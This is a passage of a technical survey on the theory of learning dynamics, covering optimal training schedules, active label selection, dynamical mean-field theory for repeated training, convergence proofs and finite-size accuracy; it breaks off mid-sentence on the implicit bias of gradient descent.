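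At a constant learning rate of 3 and with no ridge penalty, the best order is easy, hard, easy, which gives a lower final error than easy-to-hard or hard-to-easy training. Ending on easy examples improves the alignment with the teacher, while ending on hard ones leaves the irrelevant weights smaller. Easy examples cannot change the irrelevant weights because the corresponding inputs are zero. The three-stage order is a compromise between these effects. With a strong ridge penalty, which shrinks the irrelevant weights anyway, hard-to-easy training is best.

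The best order of examples changes again when the learning rate is optimized too. Easy-to-hard training was then best in every case tested, with a sharp drop in the learning rate when the hard examples begin. The error was substantially lower than with any of the constant-rate schedules. This may help explain why experiments on curricula have given mixed results, since the best order depends on settings that the experimenter may not have tuned.

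Dropout switches off hidden units at random during training. Mignacco and Mori study a student with two hidden units and a teacher with one, and control the probability that each student unit is active. If both units are always active, they receive the same noise at every step, and their errors reinforce each other when the network adds their outputs. Dropout makes the errors less similar, but each unit also learns more slowly. The best schedule therefore starts without dropout and introduces it gradually once the student's alignment with the teacher stops improving quickly. When the labels are noisier, dropout should start earlier. This schedule gives a lower final error than the constant activation probability of 0.68 that they use for comparison.

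In a third problem, a network learns to reconstruct clean inputs from corrupted ones. The best schedule lowers the corruption at first and raises it moderately towards the end. Compared with training constantly at the corruption level of the test, this schedule improves the result by about 10–30% of the total reduction in error that the constant schedule achieves. A separate calculation kept the corruption constant and varied the number of corrupted copies made from each clean input. For the same total number of copies, using more of them later in training improved the result by up to 10%.

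### Choosing which examples to label

Labels can be expensive even when inputs are plentiful, as with X-ray images that need an expert's diagnosis. In the model of Cui and colleagues, unlabelled Gaussian inputs arrive one at a time, and a linear teacher determines their labels. A selection rule based on the size of the student's output, |h|, sets which inputs are labelled. The student makes an AdaTron update on each labelled input, and its weights stay the same otherwise. The budget covers labels for a fixed fraction of the inputs.

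Many existing rules choose the inputs closest to the student's boundary, where it is least certain. This works poorly for the AdaTron when the number of labels is limited, because the size of its correction is proportional to |h|, so the closest inputs hardly change the weights. Inputs far from the boundary are also a poor choice, since the student rarely gets them wrong. Cui and colleagues calculate which labels reduce the error by more than a fixed amount per label. For a wide range of settings, these are the labels of inputs with |h| between two thresholds.

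This rule is still short-sighted, because it is based only on the immediate reduction in error. The researchers therefore optimised both thresholds over the whole run. In their example, with T = 20 and labels for 40% of the inputs, the short-sighted rule starts with a wide band and runs out of labels before the end. The optimised band is narrow from the start and shrinks as the student improves. It gives the lowest final error of the six policies they compare, including random selection, and its advantage is largest when labels are scarce. They show the size of this advantage only in plots.

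The best rule is different if mistakes during training also matter. Suppose each mistake costs 1 and each label has a fixed price below ½. Under the short-sighted rule, the student buys a label whenever its probability of error exceeds the price. This selects the inputs closest to the boundary, because buying their labels avoids likely mistakes. Under the optimised schedule, the student also selects these inputs but buys more labels early on, since each one helps prevent later mistakes. The advantage of the optimised schedule over the short-sighted rule grows with the price of a label.

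The short-sighted rule already saves many labels. With a labelling penalty of 0.2 and a learning rate of 2, the formulas of Cui and colleagues give a test error of about 3.0/t, twice the 1.5/t of an AdaTron student that receives every label. But to cut its error tenfold, the short-sighted student needs only about 15 more labels per input dimension, whereas the fully labelled student needs ten times as many labels. This efficiency depends on the update rule. They conjecture that with logistic loss, the number of labels grows as t^(2/3) instead of ln t.

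### How much one must know about the data

The main objection to these schedules is that computing them requires knowing how the data are generated. Even the simple formula η = e/(e + σ²) depends on the noise variance and the distance to an unknown teacher, which is why Collins-Woodfin and colleagues call such rules idealised.

In the simple case, approximate knowledge is enough to choose a good learning rate. A rate of 1/t at late times also gives e ≈ σ²/t and can be set without knowing σ², while a rate of 2/t raises the error by only a third. Both rates rely on the inputs having the same known variance in every direction. AdaGrad-Norm, a practical method that sets the rate from the sizes of past gradients, requires less information but does worse here. Collins-Woodfin and colleagues show that its rate falls only as 1/√t when labels are noisy, so the error also falls as 1/√t.

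A second reply is that the general shape of a schedule may carry over even if its exact timing does not. Bordelon and Mori prove something like this within their model, where many decay profiles give the same exponent as the optimal one, provided the initial rate scales correctly with T. They also trained image classifiers and found that the best initial rate hardly depended on the length of training when the rate decayed to zero, as the theory predicts for β larger than γ. For language models with 125 million parameters, the best initial rate still fell with longer training, as the theory predicts for β smaller than γ. But they found this by trying many rates, and they have no practical way yet to predict the schedule from measured properties of the data.

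Mignacco and Mori tested the easy-hard-easy order on photographs placed beside either a black square or random noise. They trained a small convolutional network on 50,000 images, using each once, at a constant learning rate. Averaged over 30 runs, the error was lowest when the first 35% of images were easy, the next 50% hard and the last 15% easy. Both two-stage orders gave higher errors. This supports the predicted order, although they found the 35% by trying different values.

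Their test on handwritten zeros and ones is closer to a full application. They estimated the two cluster centres and variances from the images, computed a corruption schedule, and used it to train a network on 784 images. This improved on constant corruption by up to 40%. However, the initial weights already had some overlap with the cluster centres, and a practitioner would have to arrange that. The computed schedule raised the corruption first and lowered it later, the reverse of the typical pattern on synthetic data, so copying the synthetic pattern would have been a mistake.

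Cui and colleagues tested a simplified rule on chest X-rays, requesting a label when |h| is below K/t. With K tuned, the rule did well against four published selection rules. With the theoretical value of K, it requested too many labels. They tuned K and the competing rules' settings after seeing the results of the whole stream, which isn't possible when decisions have to be made as the data arrive.

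All these calculations also assume that each step uses a new example. Mignacco and Mori suggest extending the method to repeated examples with dynamical mean-field theory, which replaces the equations for m and q with equations that track the whole history of training.

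## Training repeatedly on the same examples

Most training runs go through a fixed set of examples many times, so m and q no longer obey closed equations. Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) provides equations that also include the training history. Physicists developed the method in the early 1980s for spin glasses, which are magnets with random interactions. *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2026) lists later uses in neuroscience and ecology and gives a step-by-step introduction for simple learning problems.

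### How an example affects its own output

For repeated training it is convenient to measure time differently. A gradient step with learning rate η now advances time by η, so t is the number of steps multiplied by η. For small η, gradient descent on the training loss becomes

dw/dt = −λw + Σ s_μ(t) f_μ(t) x_μ/√d, with f_μ = −y_μ ℓ′(y_μ h_μ),

where h_μ = w·x_μ/√d is the current output on example μ, and f_μ is the same correction as in online learning. The switch s_μ(t) is 1 while the example is in the mini-batch and 0 otherwise. With full-batch training it is always 1.

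Each coordinate of x_μ/√d is of order 1/√d, so one example hardly changes any single weight. It also hardly changes the output on any other example, because two independent noise vectors are nearly perpendicular. But in a short time δt, the example's term adds f_μ (|x_μ|²/d) δt = Δ f_μ δt to its own output h_μ, and this change does not shrink as d grows. When examples are reused, the change alters f_μ at the next step, whereas in online learning it has no later effect because each example is used only once.

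Each example also has an indirect effect of the same size on its own output, through the other examples. When example 1 changes the weights slightly, the output on example 2 changes by an amount proportional to x₁·x₂/d, which is of order 1/√d. This alters the correction from example 2, which in turn changes the output on example 1 and contributes another factor of x₁·x₂/d. The product (x₁·x₂/d)² is of order 1/d and doesn't depend on the random sign of x₁·x₂. The contributions from all n examples therefore add up instead of cancelling, giving a total of order n/d = α.

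*Rigorous dynamical mean field theory for stochastic gradient descent methods* (Gerbelot, Troiani and colleagues, 2022) first analyses gradient descent with an entirely new training set at every step. Each step then multiplies a typical weight by a number and adds Gaussian noise that is independent of all earlier noise. When the training set is fixed, the update also includes sums over all earlier steps.

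### Adding one example

The cavity method derives these sums by comparing training on n examples with training on n + 1. *Out-of-equilibrium dynamical mean-field equations for the perceptron model* (Agoritsas, Biroli and colleagues, 2017) applied it to full-batch training on random inputs with random labels. They were interested in the physics of glasses, and with random labels there is no generalisation error to study. Mignacco and colleagues extended the theory to Gaussian clusters, mini-batches and a ridge penalty.

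Let w(t) be the weights during training on n examples, and take one more example from the mixture, with label y and noise vector z. The output on it is

y m(t) + √Δ ω(t), with ω(t) = w(t)·z/√d.

The weights don't depend on z, so ω(t) is Gaussian. Its covariance between times t and t′ is w(t)·w(t′)/d, which is the correlation function C(t,t′). So m and C determine the distribution of the whole curve of outputs on an unseen example.

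Now repeat the training run with this example included. The equation for the weights gains the term s f x/√d, a small push at every moment. Because the push is small, its effect on the weights is linear to leading order. One can write the change in weight i at time t as a sum over all earlier pushes on every weight j. To get the change in the output on the new example, one multiplies by x_i and sums over i, so each term contains a product x_i x_j. The products with i ≠ j have random signs and cancel. Those with i = j average to Δ, and they leave the response function R(t,t′), the average effect of a push on the same weight later on:

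h(t) = y m(t) + √Δ ω(t) + Δ ∫₀ᵗ R(t,t′) s(t′) f(t′) dt′.

Without the integral, this is the output on an unseen example. The integral is the example's total effect on its own output. It includes the indirect effect through the other examples, because R describes how the whole training process responds to a push. Since f depends on h, the output at each time depends on the outputs at all earlier times. The added example has no special properties, so the same equation describes every example in the training set.

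In linear regression, how long such effects last depends on α. Bordelon and Pehlevan calculate R for inputs of unit variance and a squared loss averaged over the training set. For α below 1, R settles at 1 − α. At α = 0.5, half of a push remains forever, because the d/2 training examples leave d/2 directions in which the weights can move without changing any training output. For α above 1, the effect of a push eventually decays exponentially at a rate of (1 − 1/√α)². The decay time is 4 at α = 4, about 12 at α = 2, and about 460 at α = 1.1.

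### Adding one weight

The equation for h(t) still contains the unknown functions C and R, which describe the weights. To find them, we add an input coordinate and follow its weight w₀(t). We assume for now that the cluster centre has no component along this coordinate, so the coordinate's value in example μ is pure noise, √Δ z_μ.

As long as w₀ has no effect on the outputs, the corrections f_μ are independent of the z_μ. The total force on w₀ is then a sum of n independent terms of random sign, √Δ s_μ f_μ z_μ/√d. This is a Gaussian noise ξ(t) with the covariance

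M_C(t,t′) = αΔ E[s(t) s(t′) f(t) f(t′)],

called the noise kernel.

In fact w₀ shifts the output on example μ by √Δ w₀ z_μ/√d. The shift changes f_μ, and the change acts back on w₀ with another factor z_μ. The product contains z_μ², so the contributions again add up. Part of this reaction is immediate and equals −λ̂(t) w₀(t), with

λ̂(t) = αΔ E[s(t) ℓ″(y h(t))].

The rest is delayed, because changing f_μ at time t′ also changes the output on example μ afterwards. Together, these effects give

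dw₀/dt = −[λ + λ̂(t)] w₀(t) + ∫₀ᵗ M_R(t,t′) w₀(t′) dt′ + ξ(t),

where M_R is the memory kernel:

M_R(t,t′) = αΔ ∂E[s(t) f(t)]/∂P(t′), for t′ earlier than t.

Here P(t′) is a small amount added to the output at time t′ when calculating f. The derivative measures how much P(t′) affects the average correction at the later time t.

A push at time t′ raises w₀ by one unit. From then on, the difference between the pushed and unpushed weights obeys the same equation without the noise, so the response function R(t,t′) is the solution of that noiseless equation that starts from 1 at time t′.

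### The equations for two clusters

One can now combine the two steps into a single random process for one training example, which is the form that Mignacco and colleagues use. Split the example's noise vector into its component ζ along the line joining the cluster centres, which is standard normal and fixed, and everything perpendicular to that line. Let g(t) be the contribution of the perpendicular noise to the output, divided by √Δ. In the notation used here, their equations are

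h(t) = y m(t) + √Δ [m(t) ζ + g(t)],

dg/dt = −[λ + λ̂(t)] g(t) + √Δ s(t) f(t) + ∫₀ᵗ M_R(t,t′) g(t′) dt′ + ξ(t),

dm/dt = −λ m(t) + α E[s(t) f(t) (y + √Δ ζ)].

The process starts at g(0), a normal random variable with variance q(0), the variance of the initial weights. E denotes the average over the label, ζ, g(0), the noise ξ and the switching of s.

The equation for g has the same form as the one for a single weight because g is a weighted sum of many weights. The extra term in the equation for g, √Δ s f, is the example's direct effect on its own output. With logistic loss, this term always moves the output towards the correct label.

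The function λ̂ acts on g and on individual weights in the same way as the ridge penalty λ, but it arises from training itself, not from a term added to the loss. Raising a weight changes the outputs on all the examples, and when the loss is convex, the resulting change in the gradient opposes the increase. For full-batch training with logistic loss from zero weights, λ̂ starts at αΔ/4 because ℓ″(0) = ¼. It tends to fall later because ℓ″ is small for examples that the student classifies confidently.

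The memory kernel M_R describes how this opposition changes over time. If a weight rises and stays at its new value, the outputs shift at first, but the other weights then adjust and partly undo the shift. The gradient therefore opposes the rise less strongly than before. The kernel is usually positive for a convex loss, and its integral cancels part of the self-generated penalty.

The noise ξ comes from the finite training set, so it is present even in full-batch training, where the algorithm is deterministic after initialisation. It represents the accidental patterns in the training inputs. These patterns stay the same from step to step, so ξ(t) and ξ(t′) are usually strongly correlated. If every step used new examples, the noise at different steps would be independent.

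The equation for m has no separate memory term because the centre direction is a single known direction. A training input has the component y + √Δ ζ along it, so one can calculate the force in that direction directly. The history of training still affects m through the output h, which determines f.

The equations are self-consistent because the kernels are averages over the random process, and simulating that process requires the kernels. For linear regression and certain spin glasses, C and R obey closed equations, so no simulation is necessary. They do not for the logistic loss, because f is a nonlinear function of h. The output on a training example is then not Gaussian, and its covariance does not determine the averages.

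### The path-integral derivation

Mignacco and colleagues derive the equations with a path integral instead of the cavity method. They integrate over every conceivable path of the weights through training, with a factor that excludes paths that violate the update rule. The integral equals 1 for any training set, so they can average it directly over training sets. Many static calculations have to average the logarithm of a similar integral, which requires another technique, the replica trick.

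After the average, the individual examples and weights no longer appear. The integrand has the form e^(dS), where S depends on m and on functions of two times that contain C and R. For large d, only the stationary point of S matters, and the DMFT equations are the conditions for that point. Mignacco describes the path-integral and cavity methods as equivalent. Bordelon and Pehlevan use both methods for linear regression and obtain the same equations. The cavity derivation makes the origin of each term easier to see, while the path integral is shorter and resembles a static calculation.

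### Training and test error from the same solution

A solution of the equations gives the errors at every moment of training. The sum of the losses on the training examples, without the ridge term and divided by d, is

α E[ℓ(y h(t))].

The training accuracy is the probability that y h(t) is positive. Both averages include examples that are outside the current mini-batch.

For the test error one also needs q(t) = C(t,t). Mignacco and colleagues give equations for C and R, and their solution for q is

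q(t) = m(t)² + R(t,0)² q(0) + ∫₀ᵗ∫₀ᵗ R(t,a) R(t,a′) M_C(a,a′) da da′.

The three terms are the squared length along the centre, what remains of the initial weights, and the accumulated noise from the training set. Substituting m and q into the error formula for the mixture gives the generalisation error.

Training and test error differ only because each training example affects its own output. The integral in the cavity equation for h(t) represents this effect. Without it, outputs would have the same distribution on training examples as on new ones, and the two errors would be equal.

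### Mini-batches in continuous time

In ordinary SGD, each example enters the mini-batch with probability b, independently at every step. The continuous equation requires the limit η → 0, in which the switch s_μ(t) changes infinitely often in any time interval and so has no limiting path. Its random effects also average out, because a time interval of length 1 contains 1/η independent draws, and the fraction that include a given example approaches b. The result is gradient descent with the data term multiplied by b and no mini-batch noise.

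Mignacco and colleagues therefore introduced persistent SGD, in which an example stays in or out of the mini-batch for some time. In a step of length η, the switching probabilities are

η/τ for an example outside the batch to enter it,

η(1 − b)/(bτ) for an example inside the batch to leave it.

An example spends an average time τ outside the batch and τb/(1 − b) inside it, so at any moment a fraction b of the training set is in use. For b = 0.3 and τ = 1/0.6, one of the settings studied, these times are about 1.67 outside and 0.71 inside. With a learning rate η = 0.2, that is roughly eight steps outside and between three and four inside. Setting τ = η/b gives ordinary SGD.

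Because the switching rates don't depend on η, the process has a well-defined limit as η → 0, which Mignacco and colleagues call stochastic gradient flow. Two moments that are close together usually share the same value of s, and the average of s(t)s(t′) is

b² + b(1 − b) e^(−|t − t′|/(bτ)).

The second term is the additional correlation due to persistence. It lasts for a time of about bτ. In ordinary SGD it lasts only one step, so its contribution to the double integral for q is proportional to η and disappears in the limit.

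One can also compute predictions without the continuous limit, by solving the equations in discrete time with a time step equal to the learning rate and drawing s as in ordinary SGD. Gerbelot and colleagues derive these discrete equations for a batch that is a fixed fraction of the training set.

Later work found continuous-time limits for other versions of SGD. *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models* (2026) derives one for standard multi-pass SGD, using a Poisson process to represent the random sampling of examples. As n/d grows, its equations simplify to a form that connects them with the theory of online learning. Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory*, study small batches and recover online SGD as a special case. Their "stochastic gradient flow"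 is a stochastic differential equation that approximates SGD, so it differs from the process with persistent batches.

### The first two steps from zero weights

The first steps of full-batch training are simple enough to calculate by hand. Take logistic loss and no ridge penalty, and start from w = 0. Every output is zero, so f = y/2 for every example. The discrete form of the equation for m gives

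m = ηα E[(y/2)(y + √Δ ζ)] = ηα/2.

The noise kernel at time zero is M_C(0,0) = αΔ/4. The penalty and memory terms multiply weights that are still zero, so the noise adds η²αΔ/4 to the squared norm:

q = η²(α² + αΔ)/4.

The ratio q/m² is 1 + Δ/α, the same as for the averaging classifier, so the equations reproduce the Bayes-optimal first step. If the first step uses only a fraction b of the examples, αb replaces α in both formulas. With α = 2, Δ = 0.5 and b = 0.3, the error after one step is about 0.148, compared with 0.103 when the step uses all the examples.

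The equations also reproduce the averaging classifier's lower training error, because each example raises its own value of yh by ηΔ/2.

Reusing examples starts to make a difference at the second step. For η = 0.2, α = 2 and Δ = 0.5, the table compares a second full-batch step on the same examples with a step on n new ones.

| | After one step | Second step, same examples | Second step, new examples |
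|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap m | 0.200 | 0.365 | 0.370 |
| Squared norm q | 0.050 | 0.167 | 0.154 |
| Test error | 0.103 | 0.103 | 0.091 |

The overlap is almost the same in both cases, and the main difference is in the noise. With the same examples, the correlation between ξ at the first and second steps is about 0.996, so the noise pushes the weights in nearly the same direction twice. The noise and the overlap grow at almost the same rate, so the direction of the weights hardly changes. With new examples, the second noise vector is independent of the first and nearly perpendicular to it, so the noise grows more slowly than the overlap and the error falls. The small difference in m is because the first step already raised yh for the repeated examples, which makes their corrections at the second step slightly weaker.

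Starting from zero overlap is harmless here because the first step creates an overlap. Mignacco and colleagues also study three clusters in a row, where the two outer clusters share one label and the middle cluster has the other. Their classifier compares h² with a threshold, so reversing the sign of all the weights doesn't change its output. Because of this symmetry, training doesn't favour v* over −v* when m = 0, and in the high-dimensional limit m stays at zero for any finite time. In a simulation, the random initial weights have a small overlap of about √(q(0)/d), which training can amplify. The researchers therefore start the equations from the typical overlap at the simulated value of d. The equations remain valid even though the loss is no longer convex.

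### Solving the equations numerically

After the first few steps, one has to find the kernels numerically. Hans Eissfeller and Manfred Opper introduced the basic procedure for spin glasses in 1992, and Mignacco and colleagues use the following version:

1. Guess m, λ̂, M_C and M_R for the whole period of interest.
2. Simulate many independent copies of the process for g(t), each with its own label, initial value, noise and mini-batch switching.
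3. Average over the copies to obtain new values of m and the kernels.
4. Repeat the simulation with the new values until they stop changing.

Replacing the old kernels completely in each round can make the solution oscillate, so it helps to mix old and new values. Gerbelot and colleagues give the new kernel a weight of 70% and the old one 30%. In one example, they simulate more than 2,500 copies per round. Mignacco plots the successive solutions, up to the hundredth round, for a run of 600 time steps.

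The initial guess doesn't affect the final answer. The starting conditions determine the kernels' initial values, and the kernels at any later time depend only on what happened earlier. In principle, one can therefore compute the solution one time step at a time, and only one solution is possible.

The method replaces d weights with one random process, but the memory and computing time it needs grow quickly with the number of time steps. Each kernel is a table with an entry for every pair of times, so a run of 600 steps requires 360,000 entries per kernel, and a run ten times as long requires 36 million. Computing time grows even faster. To find M_R, Mignacco calculates for each simulated copy how a disturbance at each time affects every later time, and each of these values contains an integral over the times in between. Calculating them directly takes a number of operations proportional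 to the cube of the number of time steps.

The kernels also contain sampling noise, because they are averages over a finite number of copies. With 2,500 copies, each average has a random error of about 2% of the standard deviation of the quantity being averaged. Halving this error takes four times as many copies. An error early in a kernel can affect everything that follows, because the memory term uses the whole history.

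These problems make long runs difficult. Gerbelot and colleagues report that their solver works well up to relatively short times, and they describe finding stable methods for long times as a long-standing open problem. Physicists who use DMFT for electrons in solids have developed much more efficient solvers, but for different equations. The theory also takes d to infinity with the length of training held fixed, so its predictions apply to any fixed training time but not automatically to one that grows with d.

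## Proofs and accuracy at finite size

The equations in the preceding sections are exact only in the limit where d and n grow with n/d fixed, for a given data model, training algorithm and training time T. A proof of exactness shows that, for any fixed tolerance, the probability that the measured curves of m, q or the error deviate from the predicted ones by more than that tolerance at any point from 0 to T goes to zero. Because T stays fixed as d grows, the proof covers a number of examples proportional to d in online learning. In multi-pass training, it covers a fixed number of gradient steps, each using a fixed fraction of the data.

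Physicists usually derived such equations long before anyone proved them. The cavity and path-integral methods drop terms that should be small and assume that the order parameters take predictable values. A proof has to show that the dropped terms vanish, which is much easier when each training step uses a new example.

### Convergence of the online equations

Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, proved the online equations that physicists had derived in the 1990s for two-layer networks trained with squared loss. Let M be the list of order parameters. For every step k up to Td, the theorem bounds the expected distance between the measured and predicted values:

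E‖M_measured(k) − M_predicted(k/d)‖ ≤ C(T)/√d.

The constant C(T) depends on the training time but not on d. The theorem assumes independent standard normal inputs, Gaussian label noise, a fixed number of hidden units and known initial order parameters. Each unit's output function must also be bounded, with bounded first and second derivatives. This condition excludes linear and ReLU units, although the paper applies the equations to both.

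*High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2022) proves convergence under weaker conditions, but without a rate in d. The proof needs bounds on the gradients only while the order parameters stay bounded. In the limit, the order parameters' rates of change must also depend only on the order parameters themselves. The linear student with sign labels and the logistic classifier for two clusters both meet these conditions.

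Their theorem also describes the random deviations, with a typical size of 1/√d, that remain around a fixed point of the equations. In the sign-label example with η = 1, the predicted overlap settles at 0.798. A short calculation gives the overlap in a single run a standard deviation of 0.60/√d, or about 0.019 at d = 1,000. Averaging over many runs removes most of this deviation. After one example per input dimension, the mean overlap differs from the prediction by about 0.00015. A plot of averaged runs can therefore show much closer agreement with the prediction than a single run would.

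The bound C(T)/√d is less informative for long runs. Near an unstable point of the equations, a small deviation grows exponentially with time, so C(T) may have to grow exponentially too. A deviation of 1/√d then becomes large after a time proportional to ln d.

### Escape from a symmetric start

When symmetry gives the student no initial direction, as in the three-cluster model, the equations keep the overlap m at zero, while a simulation starts with an overlap of about 1/√d. The theorems still hold, because the simulated overlap tends to zero at any fixed time as d increases, but they don't describe the later time at which learning begins.

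Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, calculate how long the escape takes. They study online SGD for weights of fixed length, where the expected loss depends only on the overlap. Near m = 0, and without noise, the overlap obeys

dm/dt ≈ ηc m^(k−1),

where c is a positive constant. The integer k, called the information exponent, is the order of the first nonzero derivative of the expected loss at m = 0. Starting from m = 1/√d, the time to reach an overlap of order 1 is roughly

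- independent of d for k = 1,
- (ln d)/(2ηc) for k = 2,
- √d/(ηc) for k = 3.

For k = 3 and above, noise makes the task harder. Over a run of length t, the random errors in the overlap add up to about η√(t/d). To keep them below the initial overlap of 1/√d, the learning rate must be at most about 1/√t, which slows the escape further. Learning then requires about d^(k−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors. With d = 1,000 and k = 3, this is roughly a million examples instead of a thousand. Ben Arous and colleagues prove that this many examples suffice and that far fewer do not, provided the learning rate stays within the same limit.

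A small change to the task can change the exponent k. A student learning a teacher with output u³ has k = 1, but with output u³ − 3u it has k = 3. The function u³ contains a component proportional to u, which gives training an initial direction, and subtracting 3u removes it. Linear, sigmoid and ReLU units all have k = 1, while u² has k = 2. Linear classifiers on the two standard data models also learn without a delay that grows with d, because their first steps already create an overlap.

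In simulations at d = 3,000, four runs with random starts followed clearly different curves while searching for the teacher's direction. This happened for both u² and u³ − 3u, and the runs for u³ − 3u used 30,000 examples per dimension. When the students started from an overlap of 0.5 instead, the runs stayed close to the prediction, and 500 examples per dimension were enough for either function.

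For k = 2, the variation between runs does not disappear as d grows. The initial overlap is g/√d, where g is approximately standard normal. Without noise, the escape time is then about (½ ln d − ln|g|)/(ηc), and the term with g doesn't shrink as d grows. At d = 1,000, a run with |g| = 1 escapes after about 3.5/(ηc). In one run out of ten, |g| is below 0.126, which delays the escape by at least about 2/(ηc) more. Starting the equations from a typical overlap, as Mignacco and colleagues do for three clusters, therefore gives a representative curve, but individual runs may escape earlier or later.

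Noise during the search adds further variation. The 2022 theorem of Ben Arous and colleagues describes this variation through the rescaled overlap √d m, which follows a random process even in the limit. They derive the process for a student that estimates a hidden direction from noisy matrices. If the signal is strong enough, the process tends to move away from zero, and they expect the escape to take about d ln d examples. If the signal is weaker, the process keeps returning to zero.

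### Proving the equations for repeated examples

In multi-pass training, the weights depend on the same data matrix that determines the next update. Conditioning can separate the part of the matrix that earlier steps have used from the part that is still random.

Let X be an n × d matrix of independent standard normal numbers, with the training inputs as its rows. A full-batch step uses X to calculate the outputs Xw/√d, and then uses it again to calculate the gradient of the data term, −Xᵀf/√d, from the corrections f. After t steps, the run has depended on X only through 2t products of this kind. Suppose for simplicity that only one product, Xw, is known. Given its value, X has the same distribution as

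(Xw)wᵀ/|w|² + X̃P,

where X̃ is a new, independent Gaussian matrix and P removes the component along w. All the information about X is in the first term, and the rest is as random as a new dataset.

With more known products, the first part has more terms, while the second loses a few more directions. Multiplying this expression by the next weight vector gives combinations of earlier outputs and corrections, plus new Gaussian noise. The terms with earlier corrections become the memory terms of DMFT, and the Gaussian parts combine into noise with covariance C(t,t′). The same argument then applies to the next step. The proof relies on t being fixed, so that the known directions are a negligible share of the total when d is large.

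Gerbelot and colleagues apply this argument directly to the training algorithm. They note that the argument resembles the cavity method, which separates one chosen direction from the rest of the system. Their proof instead separates the directions of all earlier weight vectors and corrections.

Celentano, Cheng and Montanari (2021), in *The high-dimensional asymptotics of first order methods with random data*, give a less direct proof that also covers continuous time. They divide time into small steps and rewrite training as approximate message passing (AMP), followed by a change of variables. AMP algorithms subtract a correction at every step, which cancels the memory terms and keeps the variables Gaussian. Mathematicians had already proved AMP's limiting behaviour by conditioning. Celentano and colleagues then let the step size go to zero. To do this, they show that updating any two guesses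 for the DMFT solution brings them closer together, in a suitable measure of distance, so exactly one solution exists.

Labels from a teacher also depend on X, but the argument still works if we add the teacher's weights to the student's as an extra column that never changes. The products with this column are then known as well, and the rest of the proof is the same.

Both proofs assume that the inputs come from a single centred distribution. *A Gaussian Comparison Theorem for Training Dynamics in Machine Learning* (Panahi, 2026) instead covers Gaussian mixtures, including those with several clusters per class and different covariances. The table compares what the three works cover.

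| Work | Training methods | Inputs | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celentano and colleagues | Full-batch gradient flow and gradient descent | Independent centred coordinates without heavy tails | The loss gradient and its derivative change at a bounded rate |
| Gerbelot and colleagues | Gradient descent, SGD with a fixed batch fraction, Langevin noise, Polyak and Nesterov momentum | Centred Gaussian, with correlations allowed | The loss is twice differentiable and its gradient grows at most polynomially |
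| Panahi | Full-batch first-order methods, including momentum and acceleration | Gaussian mixtures | Updates change at a bounded rate, and the DMFT quantities exist and concentrate |

The logistic and squared losses meet the first two rows' conditions on the loss, but the hinge loss used in support vector machines does not, because its slope is discontinuous. None of the three works requires a convex loss, and all allow a fixed number of hidden units.

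These theorems do not fully cover the models in this field. As stated, the first two require the loss gradient or the label to vary continuously with the teacher's output, which rules out exact sign labels. A steep continuous function could replace the sign, and Gerbelot and colleagues find that their equations agree well with simulations that use the sign itself. Gerbelot and colleagues prove only the discrete-time equations, and Celentano and colleagues cover only deterministic training in continuous time, so neither work proves the continuous-time limit of persistent SGD.

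### How large d has to be

The theorems for repeated examples don't establish how quickly the error of the DMFT equations falls with d, so simulations are needed to measure this. The table lists comparisons in which theory and simulation agree well.

| Work | Training | Input dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Gerbelot and colleagues | Gradient descent with new data at every step | 100 |
| Mignacco and colleagues | Repeated training on two clusters | 500 |
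| Goldt and colleagues | Online training of a two-layer network | 784 |
| Mace and Coolen; Cui and colleagues | Online training of a linear classifier | 1,000 |
| Gerbelot and colleagues | Repeated training on teacher-student data | 1,000 |
| Mignacco and colleagues | Repeated training on three clusters | up to 10,000 |

The comparisons at d = 100 and d = 784 each use a single run. The d = 100 run used only 50 examples per step, but new data at every step prevent memory effects from building up. The comparisons for repeated teacher-student training are more demanding. They vary the learning rate and batch fraction at α = 0.9, and the theory reproduces the effect of both on the student's alignment with the teacher.

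The averaging classifier shows why a few hundred dimensions can be enough. For two clusters with Δ = 0.5 and α = 2, its predicted test error is 0.103. Random variation in m and q makes the actual error differ between training sets, with a calculated standard deviation of about 0.039/√d, or 0.0018 at d = 500 and 0.0004 at d = 10,000. Estimating the error from 10,000 test inputs would add a random error of 0.003, which is larger than either. The deviations may be larger later in training, since each step depends on earlier ones.

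Panahi tries to calculate such deviations for a whole training run, starting from a comparison theorem that holds at any size. The theorem extends a lemma by Yehoram Gordon, which compares averages over two Gaussian systems with related covariances. Researchers had previously used the lemma to study the minimum of a convex loss. Panahi writes the entire sequence of outputs and gradients as the solution of one equation, then constructs a simpler equation whose solution has the same distribution. The simpler equation replaces the large data matrix with a small number of Gaussian vectors for each training step.

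However, the theorem applies to a slightly altered version of training, with two kinds of added noise. The first has adjustable strength σ, and the second has strength proportional to √((1 + z²)/n), where z is a real number. Both vanish in the high-dimensional limit if σ also goes to zero, which gives the DMFT equations for a fixed number of steps. At finite n, the second kind never vanishes for real z. It would vanish if z² = −1, so Panahi proposes calculating an average H(z) for real z and extending the result to the imaginary number z = √(−1). The paper claims that this step is valid but leaves the proof to future work.

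Panahi approximates the imaginary value by 2H(0) − H(1), which is correct if H depends linearly on z². The resulting correction to averages is of order 1/n. In a test with 2,000 examples and 2,000 input dimensions, the predicted variance between runs was close to the variance in 100,000 simulated runs for a smooth version of the ReLU function, ln(1 + e^p), but not for ReLU itself, perhaps because its slope jumps at zero. Panahi expects that when the number of training steps grows in proportion to n, as it can in SGD with small batches, the corrections will become important and DMFT may fail.

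## Where training ends

The dynamical equations become hard to solve for long training runs, but finding the end point often doesn't require solving them. With a convex loss and a positive ridge penalty λ, full-batch gradient descent with a small enough learning rate converges to the unique minimum from any starting point.

Without a penalty, the end point depends on whether some hyperplane classifies every training example correctly. Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification*, treat the two cases separately for the logistic loss. If no such hyperplane exists, the loss has a finite minimum and gradient descent converges to it. If one exists, the weights grow forever, but their direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier.

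### Why gradient descent finds the largest margin

Take weights that classify every training example correctly, and double them. Every product yh doubles and the logistic loss falls, so no finite weight vector can minimise it. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after many steps t the weights behave as

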